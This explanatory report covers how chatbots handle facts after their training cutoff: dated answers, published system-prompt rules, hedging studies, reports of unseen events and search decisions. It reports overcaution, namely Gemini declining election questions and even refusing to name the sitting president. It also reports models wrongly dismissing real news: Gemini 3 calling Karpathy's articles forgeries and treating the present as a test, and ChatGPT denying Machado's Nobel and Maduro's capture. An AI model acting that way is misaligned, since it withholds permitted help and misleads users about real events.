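Suppose that a flat answer scores 1 if it is current and −3 if it is stale. A dated answer scores 0.8 if the fact is current, because the user has to read a few more words and may decide to check. If the fact has changed, it scores 0.1, because an old name with a date on it is still a starting point for a search. A refusal scores 0. These values are only for illustration. If p is the chance that the fact still holds, the expected scores are

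flat answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

dated answer: 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p

By the end of March 2027, nine months after the cutoff, the chance that Pickett is still in charge has fallen to about 88%. The flat answer scores 0.52 and the dated answer about 0.72, so the model should give the date. The two scores are equal when 4p − 3 = 0.1 + 0.7p, which gives p = 3.1/3.3, or about 94%. With the seven-year average tenure from the earlier sections, Pickett's probability falls below 94% in mid-October 2026. On 5 December, when it is 91%, the dated answer scores 0.74 and the flat answer 0.64.

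A flat answer needs a much higher probability of being correct to beat a dated answer than to beat a refusal. It beats a refusal whenever p is above 75%, so a model that can only answer flatly or refuse could name Pickett without a date until May 2028. If the model can also give a dated answer, that is the better choice for most of that period. A developer who compares only flat answers and refusals will therefore allow flat answers for too long.

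Higher stakes move both lines up. If a stale flat answer scores −L, the flat answer beats the dated one when

p > (L + 0.1)/(L + 0.3)

| Score for a stale flat answer | Flat answer beats refusal above | Flat answer beats dated answer above |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 85% |
| −3 | 75% | 94% |
| −9 | 90% | 98% |
| −30 | 97% | 99% |

If the penalty for a wrong answer is −1, which is fair for an argument between friends, the model could name Pickett without a date for about a year after its cutoff. If the penalty is −9, it should start adding the date within days of the cutoff.

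A stale dated answer can do harm, which the table doesn't account for. The factory doctor who asked about blood lead might act on an old threshold despite the date. If a stale dated answer scores −5, it beats a refusal only when the fact is at least 86% likely to be current. Below that, the model should leave out the number and tell the doctor where to find the current limit.

The length of the caveat matters almost as much as the stakes. If a short phrase such as "as of June 2026" raises the score of a current dated answer from 0.8 to 0.95, the flat answer is better only when the probability that it is still current is above 98%. If a paragraph of disclaimers lowers that score to 0.5, the threshold falls to 86%. On 5 December, the model should therefore add a short date to Pickett's name, but giving the name alone would be better than adding a long disclaimer.

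### What Anthropic tells Claude to say

Anthropic has published the system prompts of its chat apps since July 2024, so readers can trace how its instructions on this point changed. The earliest, in *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024), gives the model today's date and a cutoff of August 2023, and tells it to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would when talking to someone from today. The model may mention this when relevant. This short instruction contains most of what a model needs, because a well-informed person who had been out of contact since August 2023 would know roughly how much time had passed and what was and wasn't likely to have changed. However, it leaves the wording entirely to the model. Anthropic left this passage unchanged when it revised the prompt in May 2026.

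The next stage dealt mainly with models that doubted recent news. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* (22 November 2024) forbids the model to imply that events after its April cutoff are rumours, and says that Claude "should not speculate about current events", especially ongoing elections. Read strictly, that rules out giving a probability for who won in Wexcombe, but the model can still explain what it doesn't know and send the user to a better source.

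By November 2025, Anthropic was asking for something close to a dated answer. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tells the model to give the latest information it has about elected officials, add that things may have changed, and mention that the user can turn on web search. Anthropic also tells the model not to mention its cutoff date unless it is relevant to the user's message.

In early 2026, Anthropic strengthened the wording. Its prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 told the models to say "explicitly" when they couldn't know about an event, and to tell people whenever they were not "absolutely certain" that something they recalled was true and relevant. Taken literally, the second instruction would require a caveat in almost every sentence, since very little is absolutely certain. But the Opus 4.7 prompt also added an instruction to keep caveats brief and spend most of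 the reply on the main answer, as Willison (2026) points out in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*.

The prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September 2026, keeps the rule on officeholders in fewer words and drops "absolutely". Anthropic adds that the model should flag any specific name, figure or web address it can't verify at the point where it gives it, and say it doesn't know if it has no real basis for one. The current date appears only once, right after the sentence that gives the cutoff. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that this is close to the end of the prompt, which helps with caching, where software reuses its work on the unchanged part of a prompt. This position also puts the two dates side by side, where the model can easily compare them.

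Anthropic has since published newer prompts for older models. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has an entry for 9 November with almost the same rule and a cutoff at the end of May, but without the lines about unverified names and figures. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) has an entry from the same day. Its cutoff is still January 2026, but the passage on the cutoff has shrunk from about 250 words in April to about 140. Most of the edits since February have shortened the instruction, and its substance has hardly changed.

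Under the Fable 5.1 rule, a model would answer the Corrick Instruments question well, giving Pickett's name, noting that it may be outdated and suggesting a search. The rule works less well for Wexcombe, because a model that took "can't know either way" too literally would express as much doubt about whether the town has voted as about who won. The instruction to behave like an informed person from June should prevent this, since such a person would know that election day had passed. A developer writing a similar prompt could add an instruction to use known schedules.

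Anthropic says that for current models it publishes one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off, and that other chats use unpublished versions. Because search is off in those chats, the rule repeatedly points the user to it. In a product without a search tool, such as the one in the example, the model would have to name another source, like the company's website or the town's election office. A system prompt also shows only what the developer asked for and doesn't prove that the model does it.

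### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Spec is partly a description of current behavior and partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what the models do. Users can change its guideline-level defaults implicitly, for example through the tone of the conversation, but can change its user-level defaults only with an explicit instruction.

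*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline-level rule in the second version, and not lying and avoiding factual errors as user-level rules. If someone writes "Quick, who runs Corrick Instruments?", the hurried tone could be enough to make the model drop a hedge, but it wouldn't excuse a false statement. The model still has to consider whether "Joan Pickett" on its own is likely to be true. Adding a short date to the name satisfies both rules, because it takes only a few words and keeps the statement true.

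In the first version of its Model Spec, from May 2024, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also told its models to express uncertainty in ordinary language and generally to avoid percentages unless the user asked for them. By that standard, "probably still Joan Pickett" is better than "91%" in most conversations.

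A dated answer doesn't fit easily into the ranking. If Pickett has left, "Joan Pickett, as of June 2026" could count as a hedged wrong answer, which the ranking puts below silence, but the worked example scored it slightly above. The worked example seems closer to right for this question, because the old name helps the user find articles about the new chief executive, which will nearly always mention the previous one. The ranking makes more sense for "probably still Joan Pickett", which is a claim about the present and is wrong if she has left. This is a reason to give a date, when the model has one, instead of a vague hedge.

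The second version, from February 2025, advises the model, as a rule of thumb, to communicate uncertainty when that uncertainty would, or should, affect what the user does. This also addresses much of the complaint about routine disclaimers. Someone settling a bet about who runs Corrick Instruments needs to know the date of the model's information, but the model can leave it out when a user mentions Pickett in passing while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

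OpenAI doesn't expect a written rule to be enough, and it lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques. It has also released a set of tests, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes as a way to measure how well models follow the Model Spec.

### Refusing election questions

Google has used a much blunter policy for elections. In December 2023, it announced that it would restrict the election-related questions that its chatbot Bard, soon renamed Gemini, would answer. During the 2024 campaigns, Gemini replied to such questions that it was still learning how to answer them and suggested Google Search. In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that Gemini still declined many political questions and sometimes wouldn't identify the sitting US president.

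There is a reasonable case for such a policy. Someone given the wrong polling date can miss their chance to vote, and a popular chatbot could repeat the mistake to many people before anyone noticed. A filter on the topic is also much easier to check than a model's judgement about what it knows. The refusal still sends people to a search engine, where they can look for the answer.

But the topic of a question doesn't reliably show whether the answer has changed. A filter on elections stops the model from explaining how a runoff works or saying who won in 1960, though neither answer depends on the cutoff. It also misses questions about Corrick Instruments, where a stale answer is just as likely. For Wexcombe, refusing is no safer than saying that the town was due to vote on 3 November and that the result should be available from the election office. That answer contains no name that could be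 wrong, and it gives the user the same advice as the refusal, along with a reason.

Anthropic has become less cautious since 2024. In the November 2026 prompt for Opus 5, it tells the model to help "as fully as it can" when people are deciding how to vote, and to leave the final choice to them. Claude may name a candidate who fits a person's views, but it doesn't fill out a ballot for them, and it shouldn't begin by saying what it won't do.

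This kind of help makes dated answers more important. Opus 5 has a May cutoff, so without web search it could describe a position that a candidate later changed, or recommend a candidate who withdrew in August. It can safely describe a candidate's position by dating it, as in "In May she opposed the bypass." It should also tell the user to check the official list of candidates, because its information doesn't show who stayed in the race.

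### How people read hedges

A date or a hedge helps only if it changes what the reader does. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of whom had access to replies from a fictional AI search engine. When the replies included a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's mistakes, although they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

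The result suggests that "my information ends in June 2026" may have more effect than "things may have changed", since the first refers to the system and the second to the world. This is a guess, because the study tested a different kind of hedge. Participants also benefited less from correct answers when a hedge made them doubt those too, so wording that lowers trust in every answer isn't an improvement in itself.

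Hedges should appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

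When an answer may be out of date, its wording would have to reflect the model's confidence after the correction for time, because the model's internal confidence doesn't fall as facts change. The finding about length is also a reason not to add three sentences on the history of Corrick Instruments to such an answer, since the extra detail could make the answer more convincing.

Expressing uncertainty in numbers seems to reduce trust less than expressing it in words. In *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a figure came with a statement of its uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. Most of the decrease came from uncertainty expressed in words rather than as a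 numerical range. The experiments used news text, not a chatbot, but they weaken the common worry that admitting uncertainty will put people off, and they give some support to stating a probability when the user has a decision to make.

None of these three studies tested dates. Readers can compare a date with what they already know, which they can't do with "I'm not sure". Someone who heard in October that Corrick Instruments had been sold will distrust a name dated June. A date probably helps such readers more than a hedge, but developers should test this with real users.

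### Disclaimers that nobody reads

Many users complain that chatbots attach the same warnings to everything, and say they have learned to skip them. The complaint is fair, because readers can't use a note about the cutoff to tell which answers might be out of date if it appears with the capital of Alaska as well as with the name of Corrick Instruments' chief executive. Anthropic seems to have had the same concern, since it uses its recent prompts to instruct Claude to keep caveats brief and mention the cutoff only when relevant.

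The scores from the worked example give a rough estimate of how many readers must notice the date for a dated answer to beat a flat one. If readers who miss the date treat the dated answer as a flat one, a stale answer scores −3 for them. When the fact is 88% likely to be current, the dated answer is then better if at least about 47% of readers notice the date. The threshold rises to about 65% when the fact is 91% likely to be current, and falls below 20% when it is 75% likely. The date is therefore worth including for facts that are likely to have changed, even if most readers ignore it, but the flat answer is better for facts that are almost certainly current, however carefully people read.

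This favours selective marking, but if a model dates only some of its answers, users may take an undated answer as confirmed and current. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed people a mixture of true and false news headlines and put warnings on some of the false ones. In the first study, with 5,271 participants, the warnings made the marked headlines slightly less believable, but also made the unmarked ones more believable than they were to people who saw no warnings. If dating answers has a similar effect, each stale answer that the model fails to mark could do more harm than it would if no answers were dated.

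A selective policy needs a good rule for when to add the caveat. An early example is in the Claude Opus 3 prompt, where Anthropic told the model to warn people that it might be inventing details about very obscure subjects, but to omit the warning for anything that appears many times on the internet. That rule works for invented details but would fail for outdated ones, because a name that appears in thousands of documents can still be out of date. A rule for adding dates should instead depend on how long such facts usually stay true and how much time has passed.

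A caveat works better inside the answer than at the end of the reply, where it is easy to skip and gets lost when someone copies the answer into an email. If the answer is "Joan Pickett, chief executive as of June 2026", whoever receives the email will also see the date.

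## Responding to reports of unseen events, and deciding when to search

Users often tell a model about an event it hasn't seen. The person who wanted a farewell letter to Daniel Orme told the model that he died in September, which a model whose knowledge ends in June can't check from memory. The model can mistakenly deny a real event because it has no memory of it, or accept an invented one because it has no way to check.

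The wording of a question doesn't show whether its premise is true. In 2026 people asked chatbots why María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize and why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Machado had won the prize, but Russia, not Ukraine, had shelled the monastery. A model would get one of these questions wrong if it always accepted the user's premise or if it rejected every unfamiliar event.

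### Two denials of real events

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early version and told it the date. The model, whose pre-training data ended in 2024, insisted that it was still 2024. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, reports that Karpathy then showed it news articles, images and Google search results. The model accused him of trying to trick it with AI-generated fakes and described "dead giveaways" in the images. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to switch on the search tool. After he switched it on, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for "gaslighting" him.

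Anyone can fake a screenshot, so some caution about Karpathy's evidence was reasonable. The model's mistake was to start out almost certain that it was 2024, which led it to treat each new article as another forgery. A model with data through 2024 should expect to be in use in 2025 or later, and should expect people to show it news from that time.

In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes a similar argument with ChatGPT 5.2. On 6 January 2026 he read in the *New York Times* that Machado, the Venezuelan opposition leader, had won the prize, and he asked ChatGPT why. It replied that she hadn't, but that she had shared the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024 and that people often call that a peace prize. When Earp pasted in the newspaper's sentence, ChatGPT called it "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction.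 By then Earp had begun to doubt his own memory of the headlines, and he looked for another source.

The Nobel committee announced Machado's prize in October 2025, evidently too late for the model's training data. Machado did share the Sakharov Prize, which made the denial more convincing because it explained how Earp and the newspaper might have gone wrong. But the committee announces a peace prize every October, so by January there was probably a winner missing from the model's training data, and a well-known dissident was a plausible one. The model could have given Earp much of what he wanted to know by answering, "She hadn't won it when my information ends, but there has probably been another prize since. Before that, she was best known for leading the opposition to Maduro."

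### Treating the present as fiction or a test

Some users found that Gemini 3's reasoning treated current events as unreal even when its replies did not dispute them. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked it to edit a piece on recent events. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, Blair quotes a summary of the model's reasoning, which treated the piece as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". In February 2026 another user posted reasoning in which Gemini treated live search results as satire or part of a test, although its final answers were nearly always reasonable.

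The consequences were worse in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum. While converting a website in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, Gemini offered to add references for some statements about a war. None of the links worked, and the model then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. When the user asked the ordinary Gemini app, it gave good, current links.

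These reports show that the problem occurred, but not how often, because people seldom post about a model that accepts the date. The quoted reasoning is also a summary, and a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the reports come from different people using different products over several months. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* also warns that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model "may revert to its training data". Its example is a prompt claiming that crabs are fictional, but true news from 2025 also contradicts what a model learned by 2024. The reports and the guide together are good evidence that Gemini 3 had the problem, but only weak evidence about how often it spoiled an answer. They provide no evidence about later models.

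A model may have some reason to suspect that a conversation is a test, but it rarely needs to settle the question, because the best reply is usually the same either way. Taking an invented newsletter seriously does almost no harm, while treating a real one as fiction can lead the model to make up links.

### How much a user's report should count

Bayes' rule gives the probability of an event after someone has reported it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Orme died in the five months since the cutoff. Suppose also that a user would send a message like this one 30% of the time if he had died and 0.5% of the time if he had not, perhaps by confusing him with someone else. Then

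P(died, given the report) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 76%

Out of 100,000 such cases, 5,000 people have died, and 1,500 of those deaths lead to a message. The other 95,000 are alive, but 475 of them are mistakenly reported dead. A message is therefore correct in 1,500 of 1,975 cases.

The 30% and 0.5% are illustrative, and only their ratio matters. Here the report is 60 times as likely if Orme has died as if Orme is alive. The table shows how the result depends on this ratio and on the probability before the report.

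| Chance before the report | Report 10 times as likely if true | 60 times | 600 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 38% |
| 1% | 9% | 38% | 86% |
| 5% | 34% | 76% | 97% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 99.8% |

The ratio is high for Orme because few people ask for help with a memorial letter to someone who is alive, and a friend is likely to know whether Orme has died. It is lower for a film star's death that someone saw mentioned online, because hoaxes about celebrities are common.

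The same calculation shows how far ChatGPT was from a reasonable answer about Machado. Suppose it gave her a 2% chance of having won since its cutoff, and Earp's question was 60 times as likely if she had. The probability rises to 55%. If the newspaper passage was another ten times as likely given a win, the probability rises to 92%. To remain 95% sure that she had not won, the model would have needed to start with a probability of about 1 in 11,000, which is far too low for a famous dissident.

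Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that each piece of evidence adds something new. Someone who invents a death can also invent an obituary, so a pasted article adds less when the user might be lying than when the user seems honest but might be mistaken.

### Whether to proceed, answer conditionally or ask

The model also has to consider what happens if the report is false. The threshold rule for other uncertain answers applies here too. A model that is 76% sure should go ahead if the harm from a mistake would be less than about three times the benefit of a good answer.

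If the user is mistaken about the event, a letter to Orme would waste a few minutes of their time, so the model should write it without asking for proof. The model can do this and still follow Anthropic's instruction to say that it "can't know either way" when someone asks whether an event happened.

A conditional answer is better when the advice depends on the report and the user can easily check it. If a supplier has heard that Joan Pickett left Corrick Instruments and asks who can sign a contract, the model can say what to do if she has left and suggest calling the company first. The model should ask for confirmation when a false report could cause serious harm. If an email from a "new chief executive" tells the supplier to pay into a different bank account, the model should tell the supplier to confirm by calling a number they already have, because fraudsters often invent such changes.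 It should also ask for a source before drafting a public statement that a named person has been arrested.

A model can accept one part of a report and not another. If a user says that one side in a war shelled a monastery, the model has little reason to doubt that a shell hit it, but each side has a motive to blame the other. Without a search tool, the model could say that it has no information about the attack, including who was responsible.

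### What a model can judge without having seen the event

A model can sometimes assess a claim about a recent event from older knowledge. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) examined four claims published in the last quarter of 2025 that overlapped strongly with what six models already knew. Some referred directly to older facts, and others were new but could be judged by combining several older facts. A model that withheld judgement on every claim newer than its cutoff would fail to assess some that it has good grounds to judge.

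Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, studied this on a larger scale. They used GPT-4o to generate 800 false claims about eight events, such as the Paris Olympics and the 2024 Baltimore bridge collapse. They asked GPT-4o-mini, which had an October 2023 cutoff and reported no reliable knowledge of the events, to judge each claim true, false or uncertain. It also had to choose one of four bases for its verdict and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

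| Basis the model gave | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No reliable basis | 398 | 49.8% |
| General knowledge of the topic | 370 | 46.3% |
| Resemblance to a known conspiracy theory | 31 | 3.9% |
| Recall of specific facts | 1 | 0.1% |

The model's average confidence was 2.31 when it reported no basis and 4.36 when it cited general knowledge. A model can use general knowledge, without news of the 2024 World Economic Forum, to reject a claim that the forum implants microchips in people. The model reported no basis for only 17% of the claims about that meeting, compared with 55% to 63% for the Olympics, the bridge and two other events.

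A model's reports about what it knows can be wrong. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B's factual accuracy fell to chance for events after the second quarter of 2021, but the model still reported knowledge of events from the next seven quarters. For GPT-5, above-chance accuracy and reported knowledge ended in the same quarter.

In Guo and colleagues' study, however, the model's stated basis did predict how well it could tell true claims from false ones. GPT-4o-mini rated the believability of 240 of the false claims and 40 true ones from 1 to 7 while playing various US adults. It rated the true claims 1.27 points higher than false claims for which it had cited general knowledge, but only 0.28 points higher than false claims for which it had reported no basis. For claims in the second group, the model should say that it can't tell whether they are true.

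Asking the model to consider whether each claim was accurate didn't help, but briefing it on persuasion techniques common in misinformation widened the 0.28-point gap to 1.30. Adding a reminder that true claims can use the same techniques widened it to 1.66. Some of the gain may come from recognising AI-written text, since GPT-4o wrote all the false claims and the researchers compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. In another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the briefing alone lowered belief in true claims but not in false ones. Developers who want a model to use a report's style as evidence should therefore check that it still believes true reports.

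### Notices from the developer

Developers can supply news in the prompt. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5, for example, includes a notice about the export controls that took two of the company's models offline in June 2026. The notice, which Willison reproduced, gives the dates when the suspension began and ended. If someone asks, Claude is to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and not deny that the suspension happened. It is to treat the export controls like any other current political topic, giving a fair account without sharing its own opinion, and to refer people to Anthropic's statement for more detail.

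This notice is a good model for others. The dates let Claude say exactly what happened when, and the words "if asked" discourage it from raising the subject unprompted. Anthropic also states that the events came after the training data ended, which explains why Claude doesn't remember them and removes ChatGPT's reason for disbelieving Earp.

A model should usually trust such a notice more than a user's report, because a developer has little to gain from planting false news in its own product. But Anthropic is an interested party in a dispute about its own models, and the notice links to Anthropic's own statement. A model with search should therefore also look for independent reporting. Notices also cover only the events a developer thinks to include. Anthropic won't write one about Corrick Instruments, for example, so the model needs a search tool for most unseen events.

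### How a model decides to search

A search takes time and money, so assistants don't run one for every message. The scores from the previous section can show when a search is worthwhile. On 5 December, a dated answer naming Pickett scores 0.74, and a confirmed current name would score 1. If a search finds the current name 95% of the time and the model otherwise falls back on the dated answer, the expected score is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.74, or about 0.99. The search is worth making if the gain of about 0.25 points outweighs the time and money it takes. For a question about the capital of Alaska, the gain is close to zero.

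Real products don't make this decision consistently. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, *WIRED* asked the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about the capture, along with the search product Perplexity (Slashdot, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*). ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen", and Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake.

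*WIRED* called the wrong answers expected behaviour for models with a knowledge cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees and attributes them to inconsistent decisions about when to search. When researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. More coverage was available by then, but a lack of news can't be the main explanation, because two other assistants got the answer right on the first morning. Perplexity's spokesperson said that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted fewer resources to the answer.

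CJR argues that a product advertised as having live search is defective if it doesn't search when asked a plain question about current events. That seems right. A model with a search tool should never deny a reported event from memory alone, because not remembering an event is no evidence that it didn't happen after the model's cutoff. A report of a dramatic event should trigger a search even if the model thinks the report is probably false.

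Developers also shouldn't let a model skip a search just because it is confident in its answer. A model like Llama 3.3 70B, which overstates its knowledge, would skip many of the searches it needs most. The decision to search should depend on how quickly the relevant facts change and how long ago the model's training cutoff was.

### Changes that the request does not mention

A question such as "Has Maduro been captured?" names the event, but *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tested requests that depend on a recent event without mentioning it. One example involved the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March 2026. The direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book on programming languages.

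The researchers drew their cases from 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, all after the models' reported cutoffs. For each model, they kept an indirect request only if the model recommended the person in all three trials with search off. A model that stopped recommending the person when it could search had probably found the news. The table shows how often six models answered correctly with their own search tools and a high reasoning setting. Each model had its own sample of up to 200 requests of each kind, so comparisons between models are rough.

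| Model | Death, direct | Death, indirect | Left office, direct | Left office, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 72.5% | 99% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69% | 96% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

Most of the models could find out that someone had died when asked about it, but they often recommended dead people when the request only implied that the person had to be alive. The gap was smaller for officeholders, probably because models more readily check whether someone still holds a post.

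To see why the models failed, Phukan and colleagues also ran them in a common setup that recorded every search. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and reasoning setting, at least three quarters of the failures involving deaths came from not searching or searching only for something unrelated. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23% of these requests even at the high reasoning setting. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78% of the time, close to the other models. More reasoning helped almost entirely because it led models to check. GPT-5.4 rose from 35.5% at the low setting to 94.5% at the high setting.

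The system prompt in this setup included the date, the model's cutoff, and an instruction to search before answering questions that might be time-sensitive. The models often failed anyway, because a request to suggest people who could write a foreword doesn't look time-sensitive. A classifier like the one Pletenev and colleagues trained could miss it for the same reason. The list of names in the answer can go out of date, but it doesn't exist until the model has drafted it.

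One remedy is to have the model draft its answer, list what must still be true for the answer to work, and then search to check those assumptions. Phukan and colleagues expect that an instruction to verify everything would help, but they did not test one. They point out that it would require a lot of checking, because each person in the answer who fails the check needs a replacement, whom the model must also check. They suggest prioritizing assumptions that are likely to have changed or that matter most to the answer.

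If a model suggests five people of about Orme's age to invite, and each has a 5% chance of having died since the cutoff, there is a 23% chance that at least one is dead. A search is clearly worthwhile before anyone sends invitations, even though each death is unlikely.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often models get ordinary requests wrong, because the researchers chose requests where the old answer was sure to fail. It also covers only changes that a model could find by checking its own suggestions. The researchers give an example of a change it leaves out, in which a drought has driven the animals away from a safari reserve. A model that checks whether the reserve is open will find that it is, and may still recommend it.

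### When results are missing, old or in conflict

When a search finds nothing, the probability that an event happened should fall sharply only if the search would probably have found evidence of it. Suppose a model thinks an event is 76% likely after reading a user's report. If a search would find a real event of that kind half the time, as might be true an hour after it happened, finding nothing lowers the probability to 61%. If a search would find it 99% of the time, as with a president's capture a week earlier, the probability falls to 3%. A death notice for a retired botanist may never appear online, so a failed search is no reason to doubt Orme's friend.

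The model should say what it searched for and how conclusive the search was. For example, it could say, "I found no report of this, but if it happened this morning there may not be one yet." It should not claim that the event didn't happen just because it found no report.

When a model relies on an old search result, it should give the result's date. A page from May 2026 naming Pickett can't show what happened after June, even if the search tool returned it today. Phukan and colleagues found that models sometimes searched for a person's recent activities and got pages from before the change, which made the old situation look current. It is therefore better to search for "Corrick Instruments new chief executive" than for "Joan Pickett". If the latest page is from September, the model should answer "Joan Pickett, according to a company page from September".

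Search results may also answer only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) scores each part separately and doesn't excuse an unsupported claim because it is hedged. "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" still counts as a claim, and so does changing "may" in a source to "will". This standard is sensible for reporting what a source says but too strict for everyday answers, where "probably still Joan Pickett" is useful even if no page confirms it. In those answers, the model should still make clear which parts come from its search and which are its own estimate.

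Conflicting results are hardest to handle during breaking news. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, observed in June 2025 that reliable reports often appeared later than false ones. That month, 11 chatbots failed on 40% of prompts about false news claims, counting replies that gave no answer as failures. Euronews (2025) reported an average failure rate of about 35% for August, with Claude lowest at 10% and Perplexity at 46%. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that the rate was just over 28% by January 2026. The decline doesn't necessarily show progress, because the claims differed each time and the published rates may not all count the same failures.

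For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard put 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in mid-July. The questions concerned 15 false stories spread by or for Russia, China and Iran. For each story, one question asked neutrally whether it was true and another assumed that it was. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and all six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed the monastery. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of results from ordinary search engines did. Google objected that such questions are rare, and that many of the answers NPR counted as failures included useful context. The test shows that a model with search can often reject a false premise, but it does not estimate how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary use.

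A correction should come at the start of an answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The statement that it could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. When sources conflict, the first sentence of the answer should state the conflict and identify the better-supported account.

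The number of pages repeating a claim is a poor guide to how well supported it is, because many sites can copy one false story. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful answers did. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that extra reasoning barely improved models' accuracy. Ordinary web search was not enough for reliable fact-checking, but carefully selected evidence helped. A published correction doesn't guarantee a good answer either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after writing about the false claims.

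The model should trace a claim to its origin where it can. In the Wexcombe election, the election office's own page is better evidence than ten sites repeating a rumour. If the office has published no result and two local papers name different winners, the model should say that the town has voted, that reports disagree about who won, and that the election office will have the official result.

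## Training the behaviour

A developer can write most of these rules into a system prompt, but models don't always follow them. In Phukan and colleagues' test, models often answered time-sensitive questions without searching, despite an instruction in the prompt to search first. Post-training can make the model follow the rules by default. The developer can give the model good answers to copy, show it pairs of better and worse answers, or let it try answers and reward the good ones. All of these methods require someone to decide which answers are good, and for an unseen event, that decision depends on the model's cutoff and the date of the question.

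### Building "I don't know" examples from a model's mistakes

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers. The examples usually give the right answer to every question, including questions about facts the model never learned. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argue in *R-Tuning* that this teaches a model to guess.

One method starts by having the model answer every question in a training set. If the model's answer matches the reference answer, the developer adds "I am sure" to the training example. Otherwise the example keeps the reference answer but ends with "I am unsure". After fine-tuning on these examples, the model can indicate how sure it is of a new answer. In one variant, an expression of uncertainty replaces the reference answer in the examples the model got wrong. Another variant needs no reference answers, because the developer asks the model each question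 ten times and marks the half of the questions with the most varied answers as unsure.

The researchers scored the results by average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are also its most accurate. On factual questions from subjects outside the training set, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning. The smaller LLaMA-7B did worse with R-Tuning (74.6) than with ordinary fine-tuning (78.1). These results, from two 2023 models, suggest that the benefit depends on the model.

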